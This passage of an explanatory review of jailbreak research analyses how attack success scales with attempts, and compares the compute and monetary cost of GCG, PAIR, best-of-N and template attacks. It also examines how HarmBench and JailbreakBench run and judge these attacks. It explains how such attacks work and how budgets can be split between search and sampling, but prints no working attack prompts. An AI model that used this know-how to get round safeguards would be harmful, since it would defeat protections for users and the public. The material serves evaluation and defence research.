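Both explanations could be right. GCG may raise the success probability of the hardest requests enough for exponential growth to appear within an ordinary test, even though a longer list would delay it. Biroli tested random changes, not GCG suffixes, so his results don't show that list size caused the exponential growth that Halder and colleagues observed. If their experiment were repeated with longer lists and exponential growth began later as the list got longer, the limited size of the list would be the likely cause. If it still began after about the same number of attempts, that would be evidence that the attack gives every request a minimum chance of success.

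### A power law with a changing exponent

Biroli also disputes the power law itself. On Qwen2.5-7B, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. Ten times as many attempts would cut the unbroken share roughly in half at the first exponent and to about an eighth at the second. With the stricter judge, the exponents were lower but rose similarly, from 0.13 to 0.65. No single request accounted for more than half of the unbroken share in this range, so the hardest request can't explain the rise. A forecast with a fixed exponent would then tend to be too low, as Hughes and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both found theirs were.

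To explain the changing exponent, Biroli borrowed a model from physics in which a particle must cross a barrier to escape from a trap. Each attempt has to cross a barrier with two parts. One is fixed for each request, and the other depends on the random variation that the attacker happens to send. With s for the fixed part, h for the variable part and T for the sampling temperature, the chance of a harmful reply is

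p = min(1, e^(−s − h/T)).

The "min" only prevents p from exceeding 1. If s is 2, h is 1 and T is 1, then p is e^(−3), or 5%. Another variation of the request with an h of 0.1 would raise p to 12%, but no variation could raise it above e^(−2), or 14%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the effect of h and leaves s unchanged, which reduces the original 5% to 1.8%. In Biroli's comparison of Gemma and Llama, the fixed part mattered more for Gemma and the variable part mattered more for Llama.

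For each request, h follows an exponential distribution, so small values are more common than large ones. The model needs five numbers: the average and spread of s across requests, the average and spread of how strongly requests respond to variation, and the correlation between s and that response. Under this model, the logarithm of a request's average p approximately follows a bell curve. This curve has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps rising.

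Biroli fitted the barrier model to data from two Qwen models, using 400 requests from AdvBench, 100 variations of each request and 300 replies to each variation. He then compared its predictions with a separate run of 10,000 variations. With the lenient judge, its estimates of the unbroken share were off by a factor of about 1.2 for both Qwen models, compared with factors of 1.6 and 1.9 for the Beta model. The barrier model was also more accurate with the stricter judge, and when he fitted it to half of the requests and tested it on the other half.

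In a separate test at five temperatures, the fixed part of the barrier stayed nearly constant, while the effect of the variable part changed as the equation predicts. This supports dividing the barrier into two parts, because a curve fitted only to the number of attempts could not predict the effect of temperature.

The practical advantage over the Beta model is sometimes small. On Qwen2.5-3B with the lenient judge, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. By then, less than 0.1% of the list remained unbroken, so even a twofold error in that share would hardly change the success rate. Biroli's forecasts also used 30,000 replies per request, whereas Feng and colleagues used 100. His results are better evidence about the shape of the curve than about how to predict it with the fewest replies.

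The fitted barriers also depend heavily on the judge. In a check of 500 replies from Qwen2.5-3B, Biroli found that only 14% of the jailbreaks flagged by the lenient judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter one. With the stricter judge, five of the 400 requests to Qwen2.5-3B never produced a jailbreak in 10,000 attempts. The barrier model treats such requests as having barriers too high to measure, so it can't show whether their p is zero. It also doesn't cover GCG or PAIR, because it assumes that the attacker draws every variation independently from the same distribution.

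## What does each attack cost, and which does best on an equal budget?

An attempt takes a different amount of work in each attack, so counting attempts is not a fair way to compare them. In best-of-N, an attempt is one altered request and one reply. In PAIR, a second language model also has to write the prompt. One step of GCG runs the target model on hundreds of candidate suffixes and may not produce a reply. Researchers have compared the attacks by calls to the target model, computation, time, money and human effort, and an attack can be low on one of these measures and high on another.

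### The original figures

Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with GCG on resource use as well as success. GCG's usual 256,000 candidate prompts per behaviour took 1.8 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and used 72 GB of its memory. PAIR, limited to 90 calls, took 34 seconds on average when it succeeded on Vicuna and cost $0.026 in fees. It needed 366 MB of memory on an ordinary computer because the language models ran on other companies' servers. These figures date from 2024.

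The 256,000 and the 90 are counts of different things. GCG runs the model once per candidate to compute a loss, whereas each PAIR call generates a reply of up to 150 tokens. Unlike PAIR, GCG normally runs the full search even if an early suffix would have worked, because it doesn't check for success along the way.

The published averages for PAIR leave out the calls it made on behaviours where it failed. If each failure used all 90 calls, PAIR made 1,960 calls to Vicuna for 88 jailbreaks, or about 22 per jailbreak instead of the published 10. The figure rises from 24 to 121 on GPT-4, and from 56 to more than 2,200 on Llama-2-7B, where PAIR failed on 96 of the 100 behaviours. GCG looks worse by the same calculation, at about 457,000 candidate prompts per jailbreak on Vicuna and 12.8 million on Llama-2.

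Hughes and colleagues reported that a best-of-N run of 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost $8.66 and succeeded on 49% of requests. The cost includes calls to the target and to the judge, which was also GPT-4o. On cheaper targets such as GPT-4o-mini, the judge accounted for 95% of the cost. The paper doesn't specify whether the $8.66 covers one request or all 159. If it covers all of them, best-of-N cost about 5 cents per request, roughly twice as much as PAIR on Vicuna, but if it covers only one, best-of-N cost more than 300 times as much.

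In either case, further success quickly becomes more expensive. On GPT-4o, each additional percentage point of success cost about $3 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and about $55 between 1,000 and 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro was even more expensive to attack. There, 10,000 attempts cost $3,428 and succeeded on half of the requests. These figures probably overstate the cost of a real attack, because they grow almost exactly in proportion to the number of attempts, which suggests that they include attempts made after the attack had already succeeded.

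None of the sums includes human work. Hughes and colleagues read every reply that the judge had flagged, and Chao and colleagues wrote instructions and examples for PAIR's attacker model. The instructions only need to be written once, since they work for any behaviour, but the amount of reading grows with the number of attempts.

### Counting operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues put different attacks on one scale by counting floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. They took the idea from cryptography, where a system's "work factor" is the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it. For a language model, a good approximation is

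operations = 2 × parameters × tokens.

A 250-token reply from a model with 7 billion parameters therefore costs 2 × 7 billion × 250, or 3.5 trillion operations.

In their version of GCG, each step tests 128 candidates, and they charge the gradient as the equivalent of three more. If the request and suffix come to 100 tokens, the search part of one step costs

131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100 ≈ 183 trillion operations.

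With the same computation, the attacker could get 52 replies. With the usual 512 candidates and 500 steps, the whole search takes about 360,000 trillion operations, the same as getting 103,000 replies. That is enough for ten best-of-N runs of 10,000 attempts each, not counting the computation needed to judge the replies.

Each step of PAIR uses compute for the attacker model to read the last reply and write a new prompt, for the target to respond, and for the judge to evaluate the response. Larger attacker models use more compute per step, so a more capable attacker may need fewer steps but more compute for each.

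### Computation needed to break half of the behaviours

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran each attack for up to ten steps on 200 HarmBench behaviours. After each step, they recorded the average computation used per behaviour and the share of behaviours broken so far. They plot this share against the computation and call the result a risk-compute curve. They summarise each curve by the computation the attack needs to reach 50% success.

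Their third attack was JailBroken rather than best-of-N. JailBroken puts the request into a randomly chosen template, such as a role-play scene or an encoding. Like best-of-N, it makes independent attempts.

They tested several sizes of Qwen2.5 and four training stages of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The base version of Tulu has only learned to continue text. Its developers then trained it first to imitate example replies, then to prefer the better of two replies, and finally to solve tasks whose answers software can check. The table gives the computation needed to reach 50% success, in trillions of operations, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

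| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Tulu 3, base | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3, after example replies | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, after preferences | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3, after checkable tasks | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |

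On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG used ten times as much computation as PAIR to break half of the behaviours. PAIR and the templates had nearly the same success rate after ten steps, but the templates reached 50% with little more than half of PAIR's computation.

Tulu was hardest to break after training on example replies, and each later stage made it easier to break with at least one attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks, and that rewarding correct answers may have weakened refusals. PAIR had the highest success rate after the preference stage, but the templates overtook it after the last stage.

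GCG's success rate fell from 99% on the smallest Qwen model to 73% on the largest, which suggests that the larger model was harder to break. The researchers base their conclusion that larger models resist GCG better on weaker evidence, a 20-fold increase in the computation needed to reach 50% success. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so testing each candidate takes about 15 times as much computation. Even if GCG had needed the same number of steps on both models, the larger one would have looked about 15 times as robust by this measure.

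An attacker can avoid some of this computation by optimising a suffix on a small model and transferring it to a larger one. Suffixes from Qwen2.5-0.5B succeeded against Qwen3-8B on 15% of HarmBench behaviours and 6% of JailbreakBench behaviours. The success rate rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so a longer search on the small model might not have helped.

Averages also hide differences between kinds of request. On a version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training, the computation needed to reach 50% success with templates differed about fivefold between categories of harm. Requests about cybercrime were among those that needed the least, and requests for harassment were among those that needed the most.

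Repeating the test on JailbreakBench put the models in almost the same order, although the two lists share some behaviours. In both tests, GCG examined at most about 1,280 candidates, or 0.5% of its usual number, so its 73% on Qwen2.5-7B comes from a very short search. PAIR had a single stream of up to ten rounds, whereas Chao and colleagues had found many short streams more effective. The results apply to attackers with very small budgets and don't show which attack would do best with a large one.

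Some of the successes on a small budget may also be judging errors. In one example from the paper, the target behaviour concerned downloading pirated files, but by the tenth round PAIR's attacker model had moved to a question about sharing open-source software. The judge still marked the harmless reply as unsafe. The judge saw the rewritten prompt and the reply, so an attack that rewrites the whole request can benefit from this kind of mistake in a way that GCG can't.

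### The judge's share of the bill

Ehghaghi and colleagues' formula includes the compute used to judge each reply. They give the judge's input as about 2,000 tokens, and the judge has 8 billion parameters, so one verdict would take 32 trillion operations, nine times as many as a 250-token reply from a 7-billion-parameter target.

The totals in the table don't fit this figure, because several are lower than the compute needed for one such verdict. They must include some judging, since ten replies from the smallest Qwen model would take only about 3 trillion operations and its total for templates is 8.2 trillion. GCG's total on the base version of Tulu is also too low, since the formula gives about 210 trillion operations for a single search step on a model of that size. The paper explains neither discrepancy, so the totals are at best a rough guide to the ratios between attacks.

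Even the ratios between the attacks' compute depend on how much the judge uses. With a 7-billion-parameter target and no judging, one step of GCG takes about 53 times as much compute as one template attempt. Adding 32 trillion operations to each for judging reduces the ratio to about six. Judging accounts for most of the compute in an attack that only asks repeatedly, and Hughes and colleagues also found that it accounted for most of the monetary cost.

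A real attacker might not need this much computation. Best-of-N uses verdicts only to decide when to stop, so someone who wants one answer could discard the obvious refusals with a simple word filter and read the rest. That would replace most of the computation with human time, which the formula doesn't include.

### The same number of replies

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues compared all three attacks in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. For each attack, they scored 512 replies for each of 60 behaviours from JailbreakBench. The judge, StrongREJECT, scores each reply from 0 to 1 based on whether it refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The researchers counted scores above 0.8 as successes, and also reported results with a threshold of 0.5. The table gives success rates at the 0.8 threshold, with those at 0.5 in brackets.

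| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% (95%) | 68% (98%) | 45% (100%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% (97%) | 83% (98%) | 50% (98%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% (87%) | 33% (95%) | 73% (100%) |

At the stricter threshold, best-of-N came first on Llama and last on both Qwen models. At the more lenient one, it came first or joint first on all three. Qwen evidently gave misspelled requests a reply that the judge scored as partly harmful on nearly every behaviour, but only about half of the behaviours produced a reply that scored above 0.8. This may be because Qwen answered misspelled requests more vaguely than Llama did, although the researchers did not test that explanation.

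The models may also respond differently to random changes. On a closely related Llama model, Biroli found that success depended mainly on finding a good variation, which suits an attack that tries hundreds of them. On three models with additional defensive training, none of the three attacks exceeded a 15% success rate at the stricter threshold.

The budgets were equal only in the number of replies scored. GCG ran a 500-step search and produced 50 replies after every step, about 25,000 in all, of which the researchers scored the last 512. Best-of-N did no searching and produced only the replies that were scored.

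PAIR, by contrast, lost its main feature, iterative refinement, because the researchers ran it as 512 streams of one round each. Its attacker model never saw a reply, so it never revised a prompt. They also ran PAIR in its standard form, with at most 90 replies, and it succeeded on 40% of behaviours with Qwen2.5-32B, 60% with Qwen2.5-7B and 19% with Llama. More attempts clearly help, but the comparison can't show whether using the 512 replies for refinement would have worked better.

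The sampling settings also differed. GCG and best-of-N drew the target's replies at temperature 1, while PAIR's target always chose the most probable token. Each PAIR prompt therefore had only one chance to work and could not succeed through random variation in the reply.

Limbach and colleagues also estimated the computation each attack needed to reach 30% success. They gave GCG the top rating because producing another reply takes almost no computation once the search has finished, but this leaves out the search itself. With the usual settings and a 7-billion-parameter target, the search alone would take about four times the computation they estimated for PAIR, which was their highest figure for any attack. The PAIR figure also seems far too high, because it multiplies the computation for each prompt by 75 iterations, although PAIR ran for only one. Correcting both estimates would rank PAIR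 above GCG.

None of the three attacks did best overall. The study's own attack, IHO, matched best-of-N on Llama with a 73% success rate and reached 88% on Qwen2.5-32B and 87% on Qwen2.5-7B. IHO trains an attacker model on the prompts that the judge scored highly. The published settings imply that this training makes about 1,500 further calls to the target per behaviour, which the budget of 512 doesn't include. Once trained, the attacker can write prompts for new behaviours and other targets, so the average number of target calls per jailbreak depends on how often it is reused.

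### Searching for a better prompt or asking again

An attacker doesn't have to choose between GCG's long search and best-of-N's repeated requests. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, treat an attack as a way of dividing a fixed amount of computation:

cost of improving the prompt + cost of sampling replies ≤ budget.

With its default settings, GCG uses almost all of its computation to improve the prompt and less than 0.01% to generate its single reply. Best-of-N uses no computation to improve the prompt.

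The best way to divide the budget between optimisation and sampling depends on how often the current suffix already works. With 512 candidates and a 7-billion-parameter target, one GCG step takes as much compute as 206 replies. If the current suffix has a 1% chance of getting a harmful reply, an attacker who skips the next step and samples 206 replies instead has an 87% chance of at least one success. One more token swap is very unlikely to help as much. If the suffix's chance were one in a million, the 206 replies would almost certainly all fail, and further optimisation would be the better choice.

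The researchers tested this on four open models with five attacks, including GCG and PAIR. They left each search unchanged but saved every intermediate prompt and sampled many replies to it. They could then calculate how well each attack would have done if it had used less computation on the search and more on replies. They compared sampling replies only at the end, evenly throughout, and during a final block of steps. All three did much better than the usual single reply. In the best cases, the attacks reached the same success rate with about a hundredth of the computation, or gained 37 percentage points with the same computation.

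Part of the explanation is that many of the searches did little to make harmful replies more likely, so the extra steps were mostly wasted. GCG was one of the few exceptions. More resistant models needed more optimisation before sampling became worthwhile. Repeated sampling could also change how the models ranked on safety, so a ranking based on one reply per prompt may not hold for an attacker who samples many times.

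The budget in this study covers the search and the replies but not the judging. If judging each reply took another 32 trillion operations, the budget in the calculation above would allow 20 replies instead of 206, and the chance of success would fall from 87% to 18%. The case for sampling over searching is therefore strongest when the attacker can recognise a harmful answer with little computation.

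### Which budget should be equal?

*Fair ASR* (2026), a paper on comparing black-box attacks, gives every attack the same number of calls to the target. It rejects comparing them by total operations, arguing that the total merges resources with different practical limits and that outsiders generally can't calculate it for closed models because the developers don't release the necessary information. Ehghaghi and colleagues chose operations because the count doesn't depend on the hardware and can be converted into time, energy or money once the hardware and prices are known.

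Many benchmarks use the same behaviours and the same judge for every attack but give each attack the budget from its original paper. *Jailbreak Foundry* does this to reproduce the published attacks faithfully, and reports the average number of tokens per query beside the success rate. In its tests, PAIR scored well but used many more tokens than several attacks with competitive success rates.

Measuring effort in a different unit can reverse a comparison. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) penalizes each success by an amount that grows with the square of the number of steps. PAIR lost more of its score than GCG, although a PAIR step takes far less computation. The most effective attack also depended on the target model. GCG did best on Vicuna-7B, while PAP, which rewrites requests with persuasive arguments, did better on Zephyr-7B, another open model.

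For someone attacking a commercial chatbot, the limit may be the number of suspicious requests the company tolerates. OpenAI suspended the account of Limbach and colleagues during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research grant for this kind of testing. The team then used another company's model for its main test of a commercial service. An attacker may be able to afford thousands of misspelled requests but can't send them if the provider blocks the account after fifty. A GCG search on a downloaded model never contacts the provider, but the suffix it finds has to transfer to the provider's model.

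The figure of 1.8 hours per behaviour is for finding a new suffix each time, but a universal suffix can be reused for many requests after one search. Best-of-N's prompts are less reusable because they often fail when sent again.

Developers have the weights and don't risk a suspended account, so their main limits are computing power and time. The usual GCG search takes 1.8 hours per behaviour on one A100, so it would take 360 hours for the 200 behaviours that Ehghaghi and colleagues used. Their ten-step version took three to ten hours on a different graphics processor. The shorter search makes it practical to test many models, but a low score from it is weak evidence that a model would withstand the full attack.

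## How do benchmarks run these attacks?

Until 2024, most papers on a new attack tested it in their own way. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine different set-ups among ten earlier papers. To decide whether an attack had worked, some papers searched the replies for refusal phrases, one had people read them, and others had a language model or a trained classifier judge them. A benchmark fixes some of these choices in advance so that different teams' scores measure the same thing. The choices it leaves open can still change a score by tens of percentage points.

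### Choosing the behaviours

AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues compiled to test GCG, contains 500 harmful strings for a model to output exactly, each 3 to 44 tokens long, and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. The behaviours are repetitive. When Mazeika and colleagues merged those that asked for the same thing, only 58 were left. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reports that several dozen of the original 500 amount to asking how to build a bomb. Another asks for a music video, which a text model can't produce.

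HarmBench, released in February 2024, has 510 behaviours. Its designers had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, and then wrote the behaviours by hand. They removed requests that many people might make for good reasons, such as asking for encryption code, which both security software and ransomware need. The list has four parts:

- 200 standard behaviours, which are short requests like those in AdvBench
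- 100 contextual behaviours, which come with a passage of text that the request refers to
- 100 copyright behaviours, which ask for protected books or lyrics
- 110 multimodal behaviours, which come with an image

HarmBench includes contextual behaviours because a chatbot does little extra harm by repeating what a search engine already offers. One of the researchers spent ten minutes trying to fulfil each of 20 sampled behaviours with Google, and succeeded on 50% of the AdvBench sample and none of HarmBench's contextual behaviours.

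The score depends heavily on which part of the list an evaluator uses. The table shows HarmBench's original results for two 7-billion-parameter models.

| Behaviours | GCG on Vicuna | PAIR on Vicuna | GCG on Llama-2 | PAIR on Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.0% | 65.5% | 34.5% | 7.5% |
| Contextual | 80.0% | 82.0% | 58.0% | 19.0% |
| Copyright | 2.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| All text behaviours | 65.5% | 53.5% | 32.5% | 9.3% |

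An evaluator could truthfully report the same GCG run on Vicuna as 90% or 65.5%. GCG does much better than PAIR on Vicuna's standard behaviours but no better on the contextual ones. The copyright scores are low partly because an attack succeeds only if the model reproduces the protected text. On the other behaviours, a clear attempt is enough, so code that doesn't work can still count. The aim is to measure whether the model refuses, separately from whether it can do the task.

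JailbreakBench followed in April 2024 with 100 behaviours, ten in each of ten categories drawn from OpenAI's usage policies. The set is small so that researchers can test new attacks quickly. Of the behaviours, 55 are original, 18 come from AdvBench, and 27 come from HarmBench or the 2023 competition that preceded it. The three benchmarks therefore overlap, and a model that does well on one has already resisted some of the requests in another.

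### Fixing the target

The evaluator next specifies the model version and system prompt, because a name like "GPT-4" covers several versions and a system prompt can make the same version more cautious. Both benchmarks set the temperature to 0 so that another team can reproduce the replies, and JailbreakBench also fixes the system prompts. Even then, running the same open model through a hosting company instead of locally changed the attacks' success rates by one to three percentage points.

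This setting suits GCG and PAIR better than best-of-N, and it considerably lowers best-of-N's success rate on some models. Neither benchmark included best-of-N at launch, because the attack did not yet exist.

JailbreakBench stops the model's reply after 150 tokens and HarmBench after 512. Mazeika and colleagues found that this limit alone could change the measured success rate by up to 30% when replies were judged by searching for refusal phrases, and that earlier papers had not standardised it. A short limit can cut off a reply before the model refuses, or before an agreeable opening leads to anything harmful.

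### Running the attack and reporting the result

JailbreakBench ran GCG and PAIR with their usual budgets and used Mixtral as PAIR's attacker model. The researchers attacked OpenAI's closed models with GCG suffixes transferred from an open model. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues rewrote parts of GCG to make it faster and used Mixtral in place of the closed models that some attacks had relied on. They acknowledge that this substitution can weaken an attack. A benchmark score for PAIR therefore applies to a particular implementation of the attack.

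Once the attack has produced its prompts, the evaluator sends them to the target, collects the replies and passes them to the judge. PAIR also uses a judge during the attack to decide when to stop. If the same judge awards the final score, its mistakes can raise PAIR's score, since the search ends as soon as the judge wrongly accepts a reply. HarmBench forbids using the same judge for both and provides a second classifier, trained from a different model, for attacks to use during the search. It also sets aside 100 behaviours for tuning and keeps 410 for the test. JailbreakBench's example settings for PAIR, by contrast, use the benchmark's own judge inside the attack.

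HarmBench calculates attack success rate as the share of test prompts that succeed for each behaviour, averaged over all behaviours. If an attack supplies ten prompts for a behaviour and one succeeds, that behaviour scores 10%, whereas counting behaviours broken at least once would score it 100%. The two measures agree if the attack supplies one prompt per behaviour, as PAIR does when it stops at its first success. For best-of-N the difference would be very large, because the attack relies on one success among thousands of failures.

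Teams also count queries differently. The PAIR paper reports an average of 10 queries per successful attack on Vicuna, while JailbreakBench reports 60 for almost the same experiment. JailbreakBench divides all queries, including those from failed attacks, by the number of jailbreaks. It also seems to count queries from streams that were still running when another one succeeded. In one sample record, PAIR found its jailbreak on the fifth query, but the recorded total is 30.

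### What the first results showed

At its launch, HarmBench compared 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. GCG had the highest average success rate on text behaviours, at 54.3%, compared with 40.7% for PAIR. These averages cover different models because GCG could run only on open ones, while PAIR's average includes the Claude models, on which it rarely succeeded. On the 19 models that both attacked directly, PAIR averaged 45.7%, so GCG's lead falls from about 14 points to 9.

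The researchers also found that larger models were no harder to break than smaller ones from the same family. GCG succeeded on 32.5% of text behaviours with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, 30.0% with the 13-billion version and 37.5% with the 70-billion version. Differences between families were much larger, which suggests that robustness depends mainly on training. Panfilov and colleagues later found that more capable targets were more resistant to attacks written by language models, so this result may not extend beyond the models of early 2024.

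JailbreakBench launched with results for GCG, PAIR and a popular handwritten template. It published the prompts, so that other teams could check the results or try the prompts on new models, and a public leaderboard to which anyone could submit an attack or defence. The low success rates against Llama-2 at launch reflected the limits of the attacks tested. PAIR succeeded on 4% of behaviours, GCG on 2% and the template on none. A later revision added an attack that combines another handwritten template with a suffix found by random search. In the revision's results, this attack succeeded on about 90% of behaviours with Llama-2, while GCG reached 3% and PAIR 0%.

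### Why does GCG score 99% in one paper and 56% in another?

Zou and colleagues reported GCG success rates of 99% on Vicuna and 56% on Llama-2. In the main results of the PAIR paper, the rates were 56% and 2%, although both teams used the same search settings and a separate suffix for each behaviour. The table compares these results with others for the same attack. All Llama-2 results are for the 7-billion-parameter model.

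| Source | Behaviours | Judge | Vicuna | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | First 100 in AdvBench | Reasonable attempt, with human judgement | 99% (7B) | 56% |
| Chao and colleagues, appendix | 50 from AdvBench | Probably GPT-4 | 98% (13B) | 54% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 200 standard, HarmBench | Trained classifier | 90% (7B), 87% (13B) | 34.5% |
| Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, revised | 100 from JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | 80% (13B) | 3% |
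| Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, at launch | 100 from JailbreakBench | Llama Guard | 58% (13B) | 2% |
| Chao and colleagues, main results | 100 from JailbreakBench | Llama Guard | 56% (13B) | 2% |

Vicuna's size probably matters little, since HarmBench got 90% on the smaller model and 87% on the larger one. The version might matter more. The larger model in the PAIR paper was version 1.5, which its developers built on Llama-2, whereas the first Vicuna was built on the original Llama.

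The judge could explain most of the drop on Vicuna. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 47% of the jailbreaks that human experts had identified in a set of 100 replies, and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless ones. If it made the same errors on GCG's replies, a true success rate of 99% would appear as

0.53 × 99% + 0.07 × 1% ≈ 53%,

which is close to the 56% in the PAIR paper. The JailbreakBench revision points the same way. After the researchers replaced Llama Guard with Llama 3 70B, GCG's score on Vicuna rose from 58% to 80%. PAIR's fell from 82% to 69%, so the two attacks changed places. One possible reason is that the new judge compares the reply with the original behaviour, while Llama Guard sees only the rewritten prompt. PAIR can therefore get credit from Llama Guard for a harmful reply to a different request. The researchers may also have rerun parts of the attacks between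 the two versions, so the judge need not account for the whole change.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues also attribute GCG's lower score to harder behaviours, but their revised results only weakly support this explanation. GCG succeeded on 83% of the 18 behaviours taken from AdvBench, only slightly more than its 80% on the whole list. Those 18 may be harder than a typical AdvBench request, because the researchers avoided duplicates when choosing them.

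None of this explains the 2% score on Llama-2. If the true rate were 56%, as Zou and colleagues reported, the same calculation gives a Llama Guard score of about 33%. Changing the judge raised the score by only one percentage point, and GCG broke just one of the 18 AdvBench behaviours. With so few requests, the true rate could be as high as 27%, but that is still only about half the reported rate.

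The system prompt is one possible cause of the difference. The PAIR paper kept Llama-2's long default instruction to avoid harmful content, whereas Zou and colleagues mention only a "default conversation template", which may or may not have included that instruction. The two papers may also have used different code and different limits on the length of the model's output in tokens.

The PAIR paper's appendix makes the puzzle harder because its figures, 98% and 54%, almost match the original ones. The judge was probably GPT-4, which Mazeika and colleagues list for the paper's earlier tests on 50 AdvBench behaviours. The appendix also lists 5,120 queries per success for GCG instead of 256,000. That is exactly one-fiftieth, as if the queries from one search had been divided among the 50 behaviours. If so, the researchers may have used a single universal suffix, which would make this a different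 attack from the one in the main results. To separate these causes, someone would have to run GCG on one list with and without the system prompt, and have each judge score the same replies.

### When can two scores be compared?

The scores in the two GCG papers fail Chouldechova and colleagues' test for comparability, because the papers differ in at least their definition of harm and range of requests. A shared set-up such as HarmBench can help. Geisler and colleagues' later GCG results on 200 HarmBench behaviours were within four points of HarmBench's original results for the standard behaviours, on both Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B.

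Using the same list of behaviours doesn't always make results comparable. The PAIR paper and the paper that launched JailbreakBench used the same 100 behaviours, judge, attacker model and version of GPT-3.5, and nominally the same settings for PAIR, but one reports a success rate of 51% and the other 76%. Neither paper explains the gap, and because GPT-3.5 ran on OpenAI's servers, outsiders can't check whether something had changed there.

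Teams still choose their own settings in 2026. Limbach and colleagues found almost no difference between GCG and PAIR on Qwen2.5-7B, while Ehghaghi and colleagues found that PAIR did much better. Both results can be correct because the teams used different behaviours and budgets, but neither shows which attack is generally better on that model.

Even when two set-ups match, chance affects the scores. If the behaviours are a random sample of the requests that interest the evaluator, the usual 95% margin of error is about

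±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the success rate and n is the number of behaviours. At a success rate of 50%, the margin is 14 percentage points with 50 behaviours, 10 with 100, 7 with 200 and 5 with 400. The formula works badly near zero, where an exact calculation is better. Two successes in 100 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

Repeating the same requests in different words widens the margin of error. With 500 separate behaviours, the margin would be about 4 percentage points. If AdvBench's 500 behaviours carry only as much information as 58 separate ones, it is 13 points. The true margin is somewhere in between, because a model may refuse one wording of a request and answer another. This margin doesn't account for bias in how people choose the list, or for variation between runs of the same attack, which was five points for PAIR on Vicuna.

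When a benchmark has few behaviours, comparing two attacks on each behaviour reveals more than comparing their overall success rates. Suppose one attack succeeds on 55 of 100 behaviours and another on 45. If the first succeeded on everything the second did plus ten more, equally good attacks would produce a pattern this clear only about once in 500 tests. If instead the first alone succeeded on 30 behaviours and the second alone on 20, equally good attacks would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The published percentages are the same in both cases, so readers need the result for each behaviour to tell them apart. JailbreakBench's public records include these results for the attacks it covers.

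### How benchmarks age

Publishing the behaviours and successful prompts lets other teams check a result, but it also lets developers train on them. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues intended this use, and hoped their collection of jailbreaks would help make models safer. HarmBench forbids tuning defences on its test behaviours, but the list is public and nobody can enforce the rule. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends HarmBench for both testing and repeated rounds of safety training. A developer who uses it for both has to train and test on different behaviours, or the score will partly measure memorisation.

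Published attack prompts can become outdated within months. In March 2024, the GCG suffixes in JailbreakBench succeeded on 34% of behaviours with GPT-3.5. After the researchers released them, the rate fell to about 5%, probably because OpenAI had patched the model. The lower rate applies only to those suffixes, and an attacker who ran a new search might find others that still worked.

Testing with old jailbreak prompts can wrongly suggest that a model has become much safer. In HarmBench, the success rate of well-known handwritten jailbreaks fell from 24.5% on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2.8% on the November 2023 version, but the success rate of plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, rose from 21.3% to 33.0%.

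Detecting whether a model has learned the behaviours themselves is harder. One check compares old behaviours with newly written ones, since a model that had memorised the old ones should refuse them more often. In the revised JailbreakBench results, PAIR succeeded against Vicuna on 83% of the AdvBench behaviours but only 58% of the newly written ones, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. Vicuna dates from 2023, though, and had little opportunity to learn from these lists. The same check on a model released in 2026 would need fresh behaviours, because the 55 that were new in JailbreakBench are more than two years old.

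## How do evaluators decide that an attack succeeded?

A judge can count a harmless reply as a jailbreak (a false positive) or miss a real one. No kind of judge, from a simple word search to a panel of human readers, avoids both mistakes.

### From phrase lists to human readers

The simplest method is to search each reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A reply that contains one counts as a refusal, and any other reply counts as a success. If a chatbot is meant to refuse requests for pancake recipes, the reply "Pancakes are a popular breakfast" would count as a jailbreak even though it gives no recipe. A reply that begins "I'm sorry your last batch burned" and then gives the full recipe would count as a refusal.

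A trained classifier is a language model fine-tuned on replies labelled harmful or harmless. It can recognise a refusal in unfamiliar wording, but it may do badly on replies unlike its training examples. A classifier trained on ordinary recipes might flag "flour whisk whisk griddle syrup flip", although nobody could cook from it. Limbach and colleagues found mistakes of this kind when choosing a judge. A classifier called Aegis counted empty replies as successes, and two versions of Llama Guard gave high harm scores to the gibberish that circuit breakers make a model produce.

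Evaluators can also instruct a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 to read the request and the reply and judge whether the attack succeeded. They can easily change the definition of harm by editing the instructions, but the results may change whenever the provider updates the model.

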